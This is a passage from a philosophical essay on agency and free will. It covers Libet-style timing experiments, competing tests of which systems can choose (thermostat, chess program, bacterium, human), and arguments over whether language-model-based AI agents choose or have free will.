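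Mele and the philosopher Eddy Nahmias both replied to Wegner that mistakes in special conditions don't show that intentions never cause actions. Visual illusions show that we partly construct what we see, but nobody infers from them that we never see what is in front of us. Mele also cites experiments like those Baumeister and his colleagues reviewed, in which planning when and how to act made people much more likely to do so.

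### Unconscious beginnings

If deciding is something a brain does, we should expect it to involve activity that the person isn't aware of. Deciding takes time, and the person may become aware of the result only near the end. The earlier unconscious activity can therefore be part of the woman's deciding rather than a separate process that decided for her, just as the first steps of a calculation are part of working out the answer.

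Elzein adds, following Nahmias, that the early activity might accompany conscious thoughts, such as thinking about pressing the button. She argues that earlier brain activity threatens most accounts of free will only if we assume that choices begin in a non-physical mind. She also warns against confusing determinism with epiphenomenalism, since a decision could have earlier causes and still have effects.

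Experiments of this kind pose a greater threat to some libertarian theories. In the volume edited by Feltz and colleagues, László Bernáth argues that showing that unconscious brain states determine our decisions would refute theories that require every free decision to be undetermined. Predicting decisions with 60 or even 80 per cent accuracy is far from showing that. Robert Kane could also answer that his theory requires indeterminism only in difficult decisions between conflicting motives, and deciding when to flick a wrist involves no such conflict.

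*The performance of mind* points out that the students in Libet's experiment had also consciously decided to make the movement before any of the recordings began, and that only their awareness of its exact timing came late. Andersen argues that Libet's result is significant only if each voluntary act needs its own brief act of will just before the body moves. We seldom act like that. For example, a woman who has decided to make tea doesn't need separate decisions to lift the kettle and tilt it.

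Andersen recommends comparing actions performed with and without awareness to find out what awareness contributes. Experiments on automatic behaviour, which some researchers cite to show that awareness is unnecessary, provide the cases without it. She argues that these experiments reveal three ways awareness matters: people can be aware of their goal, of relevant things they perceive, and of carrying out the action. This evidence concerns awareness as access to information and doesn't settle whether the feeling that comes with it has any effect.

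The timing of awareness can't settle whether awareness affects what people do. If future experiments proved that people always become aware of a decision after their brains have made it, the awareness could not have caused that decision. But it might still lead them to cancel the movement or choose differently next time. Even if awareness always came first, an epiphenomenalist, who believes that conscious experience has no effects, could still say that one brain process caused both the awareness and the movement.

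The experiments can time the last second or so before a movement. An electrode on the scalp of the woman by the kettle might pick up a readiness potential half a second before her hand moved towards the teapot. By then she had remembered lying awake and thought about whether the coffee was worth another bad night.

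## Which physical systems are organised in the right way to choose?

It takes a complicated brain to remember a bad night and weigh it against a cup of coffee. A thermostat can do nothing like that, although it also does one thing or another depending on the information it receives. Many people who accept that choosing is a physical process therefore think of it as a higher-order process, open only to some physical structures. They disagree about which structures those are, and four cases bring out the disagreement:

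- A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than 20 degrees and off when it is warmer.
- A chess program works out where the legal moves could lead and makes the one with the highest score.
- A bacterium, *E. coli*, swims straight for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a new random direction. If the concentration of sugar has been rising, it delays the next tumble, so on average it moves towards the sugar.
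- An adult human, the woman by the kettle, decides between tea and coffee.

### Treating a system as an agent

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics, which he called the physical stance. We can assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. Or we can take the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict in this last way is an agent, and there is no further fact about whether it is one.

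The intentional stance doesn't help with a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. For the thermostat, a description of the switch is about as easy to use as "it wants the room at 20 degrees", and much the same is true of the bacterium and its sugar. But most people who play against a chess program can't run its code in their heads, so their only practical method is to assume that it is trying to win.

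This seems to make agency depend on who is watching. Dennett answered by imagining Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone. He argued that they would still miss a pattern, which is that she could have placed the same order with quite different movements and the market would have reacted in the same way. This pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it.

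List wants a more realist version of Dennett's test. He treats the success of intentional explanations as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent, and he requires an agential explanation to be clearly better than a mechanical one. Humans pass this test and the thermostat fails. The chess program also fails, because we can describe it as moving from one board position to the next by a fixed rule, without mentioning options or goals.

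List's verdict on the chess program is doubtful. The only short way to state the fixed rule is that the program makes the move with the highest score, and he concedes in a footnote that someone might object on these grounds. The program also literally compares moves. A programmer can find the moves and their scores in the computer's memory, change a score, and watch the program make a different move. The program therefore does settle which of several options to take, even if its options are all chess moves and its only goal is to win.

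### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They ask how probable a system's behaviour would be if it were an agent pursuing a goal, and how probable if it were a device reacting to its inputs. Call these probabilities A and D. If we start out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

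They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device follows a rule that determines the triangle's next movement from its last movement and whatever is in front of it. There are 24 such combinations and four possible movements, so there are 4²⁴ fixed rules, about 280 trillion. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. A is an average over the four goals and different rates of error, and D is an average over the possible rules, again allowing for errors.

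The scores below are negative natural logarithms of A and D, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Path of the triangle | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better explained as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | A device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | An agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | An agent |
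| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | A device, with probability 0.92 |

For the magenta balloon, the scores differ by 6.85. The path is therefore e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable for an agent as for a device, which gives a probability of 0.999 that the triangle is an agent. The agent hypothesis also fitted the path much better when the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards another, provided that the hypothesis allowed for occasional changes of goal.

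Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" because its mechanical and intentional descriptions are about equally simple. They think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards a program that plays the board game Go well, even if it only reacts to the position and doesn't search ahead. A mechanical description would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. List's verdict on chess is close to the opposite.

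The result depends on which goals we include. When the triangle turned at every wall, the result favoured the device hypothesis, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. The method also uses only behaviour, so we can't use it to draw McCarthy's distinction between a lookup table of good chess moves and a program that compares moves.

### What if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a similar objection in *Discovering Agents*. Suppose a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It does what an agent trying to stop the water would do, so a test based on actual behaviour might count the rock as an agent. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would not adjust. *Discovering Agents* proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt how it acts if its actions affected the world differently.

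Their example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It ends up in the square it aims for with probability 0.75 and slips into the other with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Aiming left gives 0.30. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will aim left. The same happens if we leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. We can discover that the mouse is an agent, and that it is after the cheese, by making such changes and seeing whether it aims somewhere else.

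Humans generally pass this test because we can tell them what has changed. The thermostat fails because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They think simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

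The bacterium seems to belong with the thermostat. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food. A bacterium that reaches a useless chemical doesn't learn to ignore it, although natural selection might eventually produce bacteria that ignore it. Some bacteria adjust their swimming to how well their metabolism is working, which gives them a better claim to be agents in their own right.

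The chess program passes if we put a new rule into its model of the game. This informs the program rather than rebuilding it, because we leave its way of choosing alone. The thermostat has no representation of what heaters do, so we would have to change its response directly. Of these tests, Kenton and colleagues' comes closest to capturing the difference between a system that chooses and one that only reacts.

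### Wanting to want something else

The mouse responds to where the cheese is, but presumably never wishes that it liked cheese less. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that persons are distinctive because they care which of their desires move them. The woman may want coffee, which is a first-order desire, and also want not to want it, which is a second-order desire. If she wants her desire for a good night's sleep to be the one that moves her, she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

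Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. One hates his addiction and struggles against it, so when he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. Another is glad to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third does not care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called this third addict a wanton, and thought that animals and very young children are wantons too.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are just more desires, so it is unclear why they should represent what the person really wants any more than the craving does. If they need the backing of third-order desires, those will need backing too, and so on without end. A programmable thermostat shows that an extra level is not enough. One part controls the heating and another lowers the first part's target at night, but nobody would say the device identifies with the lower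 setting.

Watson's own answer was that people have values as well as desires, and that what matters is whether someone acts on her judgement about what is worth doing. Frankfurt replied that the series can end without being cut off arbitrarily. Someone who checks a sum may stop after the second check because she is satisfied with the answer, though she could check again. Similarly, a person can be satisfied with her second-order desire if she has no inclination to change it. Michael Bratman objected that she might lack that inclination because she is exhausted or depressed.

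Bratman's alternative starts from planning. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that intentions settle what to do in a way that even strong desires don't. If the woman intends to get up at six tomorrow, the matter is settled unless something new comes up. She then has to work out how to get to sleep on time, and her intention rules out conflicting options, such as a late film. He later argued that some plans concern desires themselves. She might have a policy of not treating her craving for coffee as a reason to drink it after midday. This policy represents where she stands because it connects what she does on different days into one life, so it doesn't need approval from a higher level.

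This is a good reply to the regress, but it leaves open whether someone is free if other people implanted her policies. Battaglia (2026) points out in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* that philosophers still offer many competing accounts of an agent's relation to her own desires.

Of the four cases, only the human has second-order volitions or plans of Bratman's kind. A chess program may look twenty moves ahead, but it has no commitment that would make it reluctant to reconsider. However, Frankfurt accepted that a wanton can reason and deliberate about how to get what he wants. The third addict can compare two dealers and go to the cheaper one. He chooses, though he doesn't care whether he is acting on the right desire. Frankfurt's and Bratman's accounts therefore describe a richer kind of choosing, or a kind of freedom, that making a choice doesn't require.

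### Does a chooser have to be alive?

Biological tests give the bacterium a much better result. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings, and they do not simply push it around.
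- Normativity: the system regulates its activity by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

A bacterium builds the membrane that separates it from the water, powers its own swimming, and dies if it keeps failing to find food. A thermostat has a boundary because a manufacturer put it in a box. Letting the room overheat is bad for the people in it but makes no difference to the thermostat, just as losing makes no difference to the chess program. According to *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), looser definitions of an agent accept any goals at all, but stronger ones require goals that are in some way intrinsic to the agent.

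Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system meets these conditions depends on decisions by the observer. They split normativity into having a goal and adapting to pursue it, which makes four conditions, each requiring its own decision: where the system ends, which variables to include in the causal model, which goals are meaningful, and which changes count as adaptation. Without a decision about which goals are meaningful, a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving that output, and a goal that values all outcomes equally would be consistent with any behaviour.

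*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects this conclusion because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. That is not a sufficient reason, because an object's speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet there is a fact about how fast it is moving once we specify the frame. Likewise, once we specify that we mean the thermostat without its designers, there is a fact about whether it adapts when someone replaces the heater. Abel and colleagues have a stronger case about goals, because it is less clear what makes one goal more meaningful than another. Biologists can answer that no observer picked out survival as a bacterium's goal.

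Johannes Jaeger and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the way organisms maintain themselves. In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), they argue that agency is not a form of computation, roughly as follows:

1. An algorithm can only work on a well-defined problem. In chess, for example, the rules fix the possible moves and what counts as winning.
2. Organisms live in a world where most problems are not well defined. Nobody has given the woman a list of everything in her kitchen that might bear on what to drink.
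3. Before she can solve a problem, she has to pick out what is relevant to it.
4. No set of rules could do this in general, because the rules would apply only to a problem that was already well defined.
5. Organisms manage it because they constantly have to keep themselves alive, which makes some things matter to them and others not.

The fourth step is the weakest. A learning algorithm can start with a fixed kind of input, such as the brightness of each point in an image, and discover which patterns are useful without anyone listing them beforehand. If the laws that govern the woman's brain are computable, a computer could in principle reproduce the way she picks out what is relevant. Jaeger and his colleagues can reply that a simulated organism doesn't keep itself alive, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. That is true, and it bears on whether anything is at stake for the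 system, but it doesn't show that a system with nothing at stake can't compare options.

A bacterium's life depends on where it swims, but as far as we know it never represents two directions and compares them. Being alive may explain why choices matter to an organism, but it is not enough to make the organism a chooser.

### Does a computer exist in the right way?

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, accept several requirements from other accounts: an agent with free will must be able to envisage alternatives, weigh reasons, decide, and control the resulting action. A driver listening to music on an empty motorway is conscious, but she has no choice to make until she wonders whether to turn off for a snack. Their view differs from the other accounts in requiring the alternatives, reasons and decision to all be parts of a conscious experience, and they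 think physics can be used to work out which systems have experiences.

Their theory of consciousness, integrated information theory, measures how far a system forms a single whole. In rough outline, we calculate this measure, φ, by first asking how much we can infer about the system's previous and next states from its present state. Then we cut the system into parts, replace the signals across the cut with noise, and see how much of that information we lose. The cut that loses the least information determines φ. According to the theory, a system is conscious if its φ is above zero and greater than that of any other system that overlaps with it.

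Suppose two switches, A and B, each copy the other's position. If we cut the connection in either direction, one switch's next position becomes a guess, so φ is above zero. If B copies A but has no influence on A, there is no connection from B to A, so a cut in that direction loses nothing and φ is zero. φ is also zero for any feed-forward system, in which signals travel only one way, however intelligently the system behaves.

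Ordinary computers contain feedback, but Tononi and colleagues think they cannot choose either. They describe a small system of four logic gates and a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates it exactly. The four gates form a whole with φ above zero, but the computer has a φ of zero and breaks up into small fragments, which would be the same whatever system it was simulating. So on their view the computer does not exist as a whole and cannot cause anything, and no chess program on conventional hardware chooses its moves.

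The theory does not require living tissue. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Tononi and colleagues expect most cells and bodies to exist only from an observer's point of view, so even a living thing like a bacterium probably has at most a trivial existence of its own.

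There is some evidence for the general idea. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is. The response is reliably simpler in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than when people are awake, and doctors use the method to assess patients with brain injuries. But Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the theory, point out in *Integrated information theory* (2026) that these results fit weaker versions of it equally well, and arguably rival theories too. They also say that Φ, the theory's related measure of how much consciousness a system has, is not well defined for real physical systems, and that nobody has computed it for one. We therefore cannot check what the theory implies about an actual brain or laptop.

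Critics also object to what the theory implies. In 2014 Scott Aaronson argued that, according to the theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person, even if it did nothing interesting. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, and Barrett and colleagues count among the theory's achievements its account of how a grid-like network could give rise to the experience of space. Most people would see the implication that such a grid is conscious as a reason to doubt the theory.

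In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the unfolding argument, which challenges whether the theory can be tested. As *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains, a network with feedback can be "unfolded" into one without feedback that has the same function. The two networks would give identical answers to every question about what they experience, but according to the theory only one is conscious. No experiment that relies on reports could therefore show that the theory is right about them. Its supporters reply that we should test it on our own brains, where we know that we are conscious, and then extend it to other systems. *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information* (2024) reports that 124 researchers signed an open letter in 2023 calling the theory pseudoscience. The number of signatories shows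 the extent of the opposition but is not an argument against the theory.

Tononi and colleagues' special sense of "cause" matters most for the question of choosing. They say a rock that rolls into an empty car does not properly cause the damage, because rocks don't exist for themselves, but they allow us to call the rock a cause in a lesser sense. The chess computer's comparison of moves is at least a cause in that lesser sense, since the computer would have moved differently if the scores had been different. Only someone who already ties real causation to consciousness has a reason to conclude that the computer decides nothing.

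### Six capacities

Some researchers now look for a set of capacities instead of a single defining feature. In two papers published in 2026 in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, the neuroscientist Paul Verschure proposes six capacities that together make up what he calls Responsible Autonomy. The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* illustrates them with the example of someone who is late for work and finds a wallet on the pavement.

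| Capacity | In the case of the wallet |
|---|---|
| Active decoupling | She imagines the owner discovering the loss, though the owner is nowhere in sight |
| Endogenous drive | She has needs of her own, such as getting to work on time |
| Leeway | She can consider several actions, such as looking for a name, taking the wallet to a shop or leaving it |
| Normative self-governance | She brings in a rule about respecting other people's property |
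| Diachronic integrity | She connects the choice with commitments that last over time |
| Experiential ownership | She has a sense that she began and controlled the action |

Verschure also proposes tests for these capacities. Two systems might follow the same rule, one because a filter blocks certain outputs and the other because it weighs the rule against competing priorities. To tell them apart, researchers would find the mechanism that seems responsible, alter it, and check whether the decision changes as predicted. If they have too little access to the system, they should leave the question open. The Brighter Side of News reports that much of the experimental work has yet to happen.

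The chess program has a narrow form of leeway and something like active decoupling, since it evaluates positions that are not on the board. The bacterium has something like a drive of its own but shows no sign of the other capacities. Several of the capacities are familiar from other accounts. For example, diachronic integrity resembles Bratman's planning. Experiential ownership is the most questionable requirement, because a person could compare options and act on the result without any particular feeling of being in control.

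*Neurocognitive free will* (Hills, 2019) gives a different list, which begins with access to unpredictability and the ability to tune it. Neither is among Verschure's six. In a talk to the Neurophilosophy of Free Will Consortium, Jake Gavenas and Uri Maoz suggested treating volition as an umbrella term for several related abilities, like "cognition". If they are right, we shouldn't expect one correct list.

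### Does choosing come in degrees?

Few of these authors discuss all four cases, so some of the entries below are extrapolations.

| Test | Thermostat | Chess program | Bacterium | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intentional stance predicts it well (Dennett) | Barely | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| Agency explains it clearly better (List) | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| More probably an agent than a device (Orseau and colleagues) | Borderline | Yes | Borderline | Yes |
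| Adapts if its actions have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | Only with its designers | Yes, if its model includes the change | Mostly only through evolution | Usually |
| Cares which desires move it (Frankfurt) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Makes plans and sticks to them (Bratman) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Maintains itself and has norms of its own (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
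| Exists as a conscious whole (Tononi and colleagues) | No | Not on ordinary hardware | At most trivially | Yes, when conscious |
| Has Verschure's six capacities | None | Two, in a narrow form | One, in a simple form | All, to varying degrees |

The human passes every test, which is unsurprising, since the tests were mostly designed with humans in mind. The chess program compares options but has nothing at stake, while the bacterium can die but apparently doesn't compare options. We can't rank the two on a single scale of agency without deciding whether comparing options matters more than having something at stake.

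Part of the disagreement is about how to define agency. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than people who discuss human behaviour. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, separate basic, autonomous and moral agency, which allows a system to have one without the others. The most relevant tests for choosing are whether the system represents more than one option and whether its selection depends on what it represents about them. The chess program passes both, while the thermostat and the bacterium fail the first.

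Much of the organisation a system needs in order to choose varies by degree. A system may consider two options or fifty, and plan one step ahead or several years ahead. It may respond to many kinds of new information or only to one. Kenton and colleagues' method classifies something as either an agent or not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses a continuous measure instead, partly because their method can find an agent in one model and none in another that is essentially the same. List also thinks that free will may come in degrees, depending on how rich a system's goals and options are.

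How much a person chooses can also vary from one situation to another. Kenton and colleagues remark that people can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others. The woman compares the two drinks after a bad night, but on most other mornings she may reach for the same teapot out of habit and so choose very little.

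## Do today's AI systems choose?

A chess program compares only chess moves, but companies now sell AI systems that compare flights, suppliers or ways to repair software. They call these systems agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) cites a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing agents. AI researchers use the word loosely, so calling a system an agent is little evidence that it chooses.

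Suppose the woman by the kettle asks such an agent to order an evening drink that won't keep her awake. The agent searches a shop's website and finds decaffeinated coffee and rooibos, a herbal tea. It writes that decaffeinated coffee still contains a little caffeine, and it orders the rooibos. Whether anything made a choice depends on which thing we mean and how the order came about.

### From probabilities to an order

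The central part of the agent is a large language model, a neural network that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model calculates a score for every token it knows, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The operator sets T, the temperature. Suppose only three tokens have a realistic chance of coming next.

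| Next token | Score | Probability if T = 1 | Probability if T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rooibos | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| decaf | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| cocoa | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. The operator can limit the draw to the few most probable tokens, or have the system always take the most probable one, which removes the randomness.

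A model by itself produces only text. A surrounding program detects commands in that text, such as a search or an order, carries them out and adds the results to the text. It may also save notes for the model to use later. Ordering the rooibos therefore takes hundreds of draws, most of which affect only how a sentence is worded or how a form is filled in.

### Which thing would be the chooser?

The model by itself is a poor candidate for something that chooses, because it has no single situation to respond to and no single goal. It is a large set of fixed numbers and a procedure for using them, and the same model may be used to order tea for one customer and write a contract for another at the same time.

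Another candidate is the helpful character that the model presents in conversation. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a game of twenty questions with a chatbot. The chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the questions and finally names something that fits its answers. But if we rerun the last step, it may name a different object that fits them equally well, because nothing in the system had settled on an object when the game began.

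The whole agent can do better if the surrounding program lets the model write "hedgehog" in a private note before the first question. The later answers can then depend on that note, and rerunning the last step should produce "hedgehog" again. The whole agent also holds the woman's instruction, reads the shop's website and places the order, so it is the best candidate for having chosen the rooibos.

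List similarly thinks that free will in AI would belong to the whole system rather than the computer or phone that runs it, just as we say that a person, rather than her brain, has free will.

Some philosophers draw the boundary of the agent more widely, to include people. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, calls something an agent only if things can be "up to" it, and suggests that a model and its human supervisor might together be an agent. Sven Nyholm treats the agency of such machines as a collaboration in which people start, supervise and manage the work. That description fits an AI agent that asks the woman to approve each purchase, but it fits less well if she says only "something that won't keep me awake" and learns what she is getting when it arrives.

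### The case for choice

List argues that an AI system would have free will if our best explanation of its behaviour had to treat it as an agent with goals, options and control over its actions. He does not claim that any existing system has free will.

A critic may doubt that language models have beliefs, since their answers can change with the wording of the question. List replies with an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training rewards a model only for predicting text well, but accurate beliefs could help with that, just as they help someone work out how to get from Prague to Toronto. Whether a model has beliefs is then largely an empirical question, and List cites evidence that some models form internal representations of where places are.

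On options, List points out that people usually want contrastive explanations, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping. Such questions are weak evidence of choice, though, because we can also ask why a thermostat turned the heating on rather than leaving it off.

He doesn't think deterministic algorithms rule out choice, because the agent's goals and beliefs can leave more than one order possible even if the computer's complete state, including the numbers it uses for random draws, fixes the next token. This argument relies on his general account of possibility, so the earlier objections apply here too.

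His argument about control is stronger. If the woman changes her instruction to "the strongest drink they have", the agent will probably order something else, and we can predict roughly what. We can't change the order in such a predictable way by changing a few of the model's billions of numbers. The agent's representation of its goal is therefore a good place to look for what makes the difference to its order.

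List's test also seems to make an agent's freedom depend on our ignorance. He says a system could qualify if it is too complex for us to explain in any other way. If engineers later learned to explain the rooibos order mechanically, it would be odd to say the agent had lost its freedom. List can answer that the success of an explanation is only evidence of agency. But then a better mechanical explanation could show that the agent never had free will.

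Frank Martela goes further in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) and argues that some current agents already meet List's three conditions. One of his examples is Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager proposes its own next task based on where it is and what it is carrying. In a desert, for instance, it may collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron. It then writes a short program to do the task, checks whether the program worked, and saves it for later if it did.

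His other example, Spitenik, is a fictional assassin drone. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports his view that we have to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict them, and that this conclusion applies broadly to agents built on language models. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains that he requires an agent to have internal mechanisms, such as deliberation and foresight, that give it several real options, but doesn't require it to escape causality.

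Voyager supports him better than Spitenik does, because Spitenik is a thought experiment and so isn't evidence of what existing systems do. To predict what Voyager will do, we need a list of the tasks it might attempt and some idea of how it ranks them. That is a good reason to say that it chooses, but it doesn't show that Voyager could have chosen otherwise in the sense incompatibilists care about. Martela calls what it has "functional free will". List dislikes the phrase because it suggests a lesser kind of freedom, whereas he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents.

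In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents have beliefs and desires. They discuss agents like the 25 characters in a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character had a memory in plain English, which a language model used to make plans. The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party, and other characters spread the invitation and turned up. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such stored sentences do what leading theories say beliefs and desires do, because they record what has happened, combine to produce plans and lead to actions.

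This supports treating the whole agent as the chooser. In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein found signs that chatbots such as ChatGPT have internal representations, but inconclusive evidence that they have stable dispositions to act. *Does AI Have a Mind?*, a 2025 HKU Bulletin article about Goldstein's research, opens with the answer "No, not yet", although having a mind may well take more than having some beliefs and a goal.

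In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal sort of agency. Such a system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought higher rewards. Butlin thinks that systems that also use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. These systems are close to what Gary Drescher calls a choice machine.

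Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning on language models after training them to predict text, for example by rewarding them when a repaired program passes its tests. This makes Butlin's argument relevant to the shopping agent, with the reservation that the model's numbers usually stay fixed once it is in use. Rewards shaped how it selects drinks, but it may learn nothing if the woman hates rooibos.

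### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not agents in the sense that matters for responsibility. His argument has five steps:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does is morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs thoughts that have meaning for it, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
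3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have no such thoughts and cannot regard their outputs as their own.
5. So language models are not morally responsible.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Keshet supports in several ways. He rightly points out that a random draw does not make anyone the author of its result, so getting different answers from the same prompt does not show that a system chooses between alternatives. Libertarians face the same difficulty when they try to explain why an undetermined decision is not just luck.

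A functionalist, who thinks mental states are defined by what causes them and what they cause, can agree but reply that Keshet is looking for the choice in the wrong place. If the operator turns off the randomness, the agent still orders rooibos, so whatever favoured rooibos must have happened before the draw. Noise also affects which option a brain settles on when two are nearly equal, and we don't conclude that people never choose. On this view, whether the agent chose depends on whether the process that produced the probabilities compared the drinks.

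Keshet thinks the words a model produces get their meaning from us, as a thermometer's reading does. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Training on text connects words only to other words, and he cites evidence that models that also take in images still rely too heavily on text.

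Functionalists reply that a state can be about something because of how a system uses it. Suppose the agent puts decaffeinated coffee in the basket by accident, reads the basket page, notices the error and swaps the item. It can make that correction without a person interpreting anything. Keshet can reply that the standard of correctness still came from the woman. But Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* that our own thoughts ultimately owe their meaning to natural selection, which shaped brains without understanding anything. If our thoughts can have meaning for us despite that origin, the fact that a machine was trained does not by itself show that its states have no meaning for it.

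The objection about commitment is stronger. Keshet notes that a model may say that people ought to keep promises and, in another conversation, justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. The game of twenty questions shows a similar lack of commitment. An agent with a memory can record a decision and act on it later, which is part of commitment. But deleting that record may delete the commitment, and it is unclear whether anything in the agent would resist this.

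Keshet also denies that models respond to reasons, even when they write out several lines of reasoning and pick one. He says they select by likelihood, consistency or some external score, without recognising reasons as reasons. A functionalist will ask what that recognition adds. If the agent orders something else because it learns that this brand of rooibos contains added caffeine, it has responded to a reason in the sense most compatibilist theories use.

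Despite his paper's title, Keshet's formal conclusion is about moral responsibility. An agent that commits itself to nothing could still choose a drink, just as Harry Frankfurt's third addict can choose a dealer.

### Borrowed goals and missing bodies

*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the biological conditions for agency that Barandiaran had helped to formulate. A language model does not produce or maintain itself, does not generate its own goals, and is at best partly the source of its interactions with the world. The paper describes ChatGPT as something like a library that talks and concludes that it is not an autonomous agent.

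The functionalist can accept all of that and deny that choosing requires it, since the bacterium maintains itself without comparing options. The biological account still explains why the order seems to matter so little to the agent that placed it, which is no worse off if the wrong drink keeps the woman awake.

*The Pragmatist Approach* presses the point about goals. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List by two researchers at Sharif University of Technology, draws on Robert Kane's requirement that free agents be the ultimate source of their own ends. However cleverly a system pursues a goal that a developer gave it, the goal did not originate with the system. The critique distinguishes three levels:

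- Functional autonomy: the system pursues fixed goals flexibly, without people directing it from moment to moment.
- Strong free will: it can also revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, which the critique says requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt and pride.
- Moral responsibility: it is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons.

It places every current AI system at the first level.

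People did not create their first goals either. Genes gave the woman a need for sleep, and her upbringing probably influenced her choice of tea. A functionalist will add that someone can choose well in pursuit of another person's goal, as a buyer for a restaurant does. The agent's goal is easier to change than the woman's, because its operator can replace it in seconds by typing a new sentence, and nobody can stop her wanting sleep that way. That makes the agent less independent than she is, but it still has to find a drink that meets its current goal.

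The claim that revising goals requires consciousness is harder to assess. A program could in principle compare its goals, find a conflict and drop one. According to the critique, this would not count without feelings, because caring about values requires emotional experience. Semler (2025) disputes a related claim, arguing that the core capacities for moral agency do not depend on consciousness.

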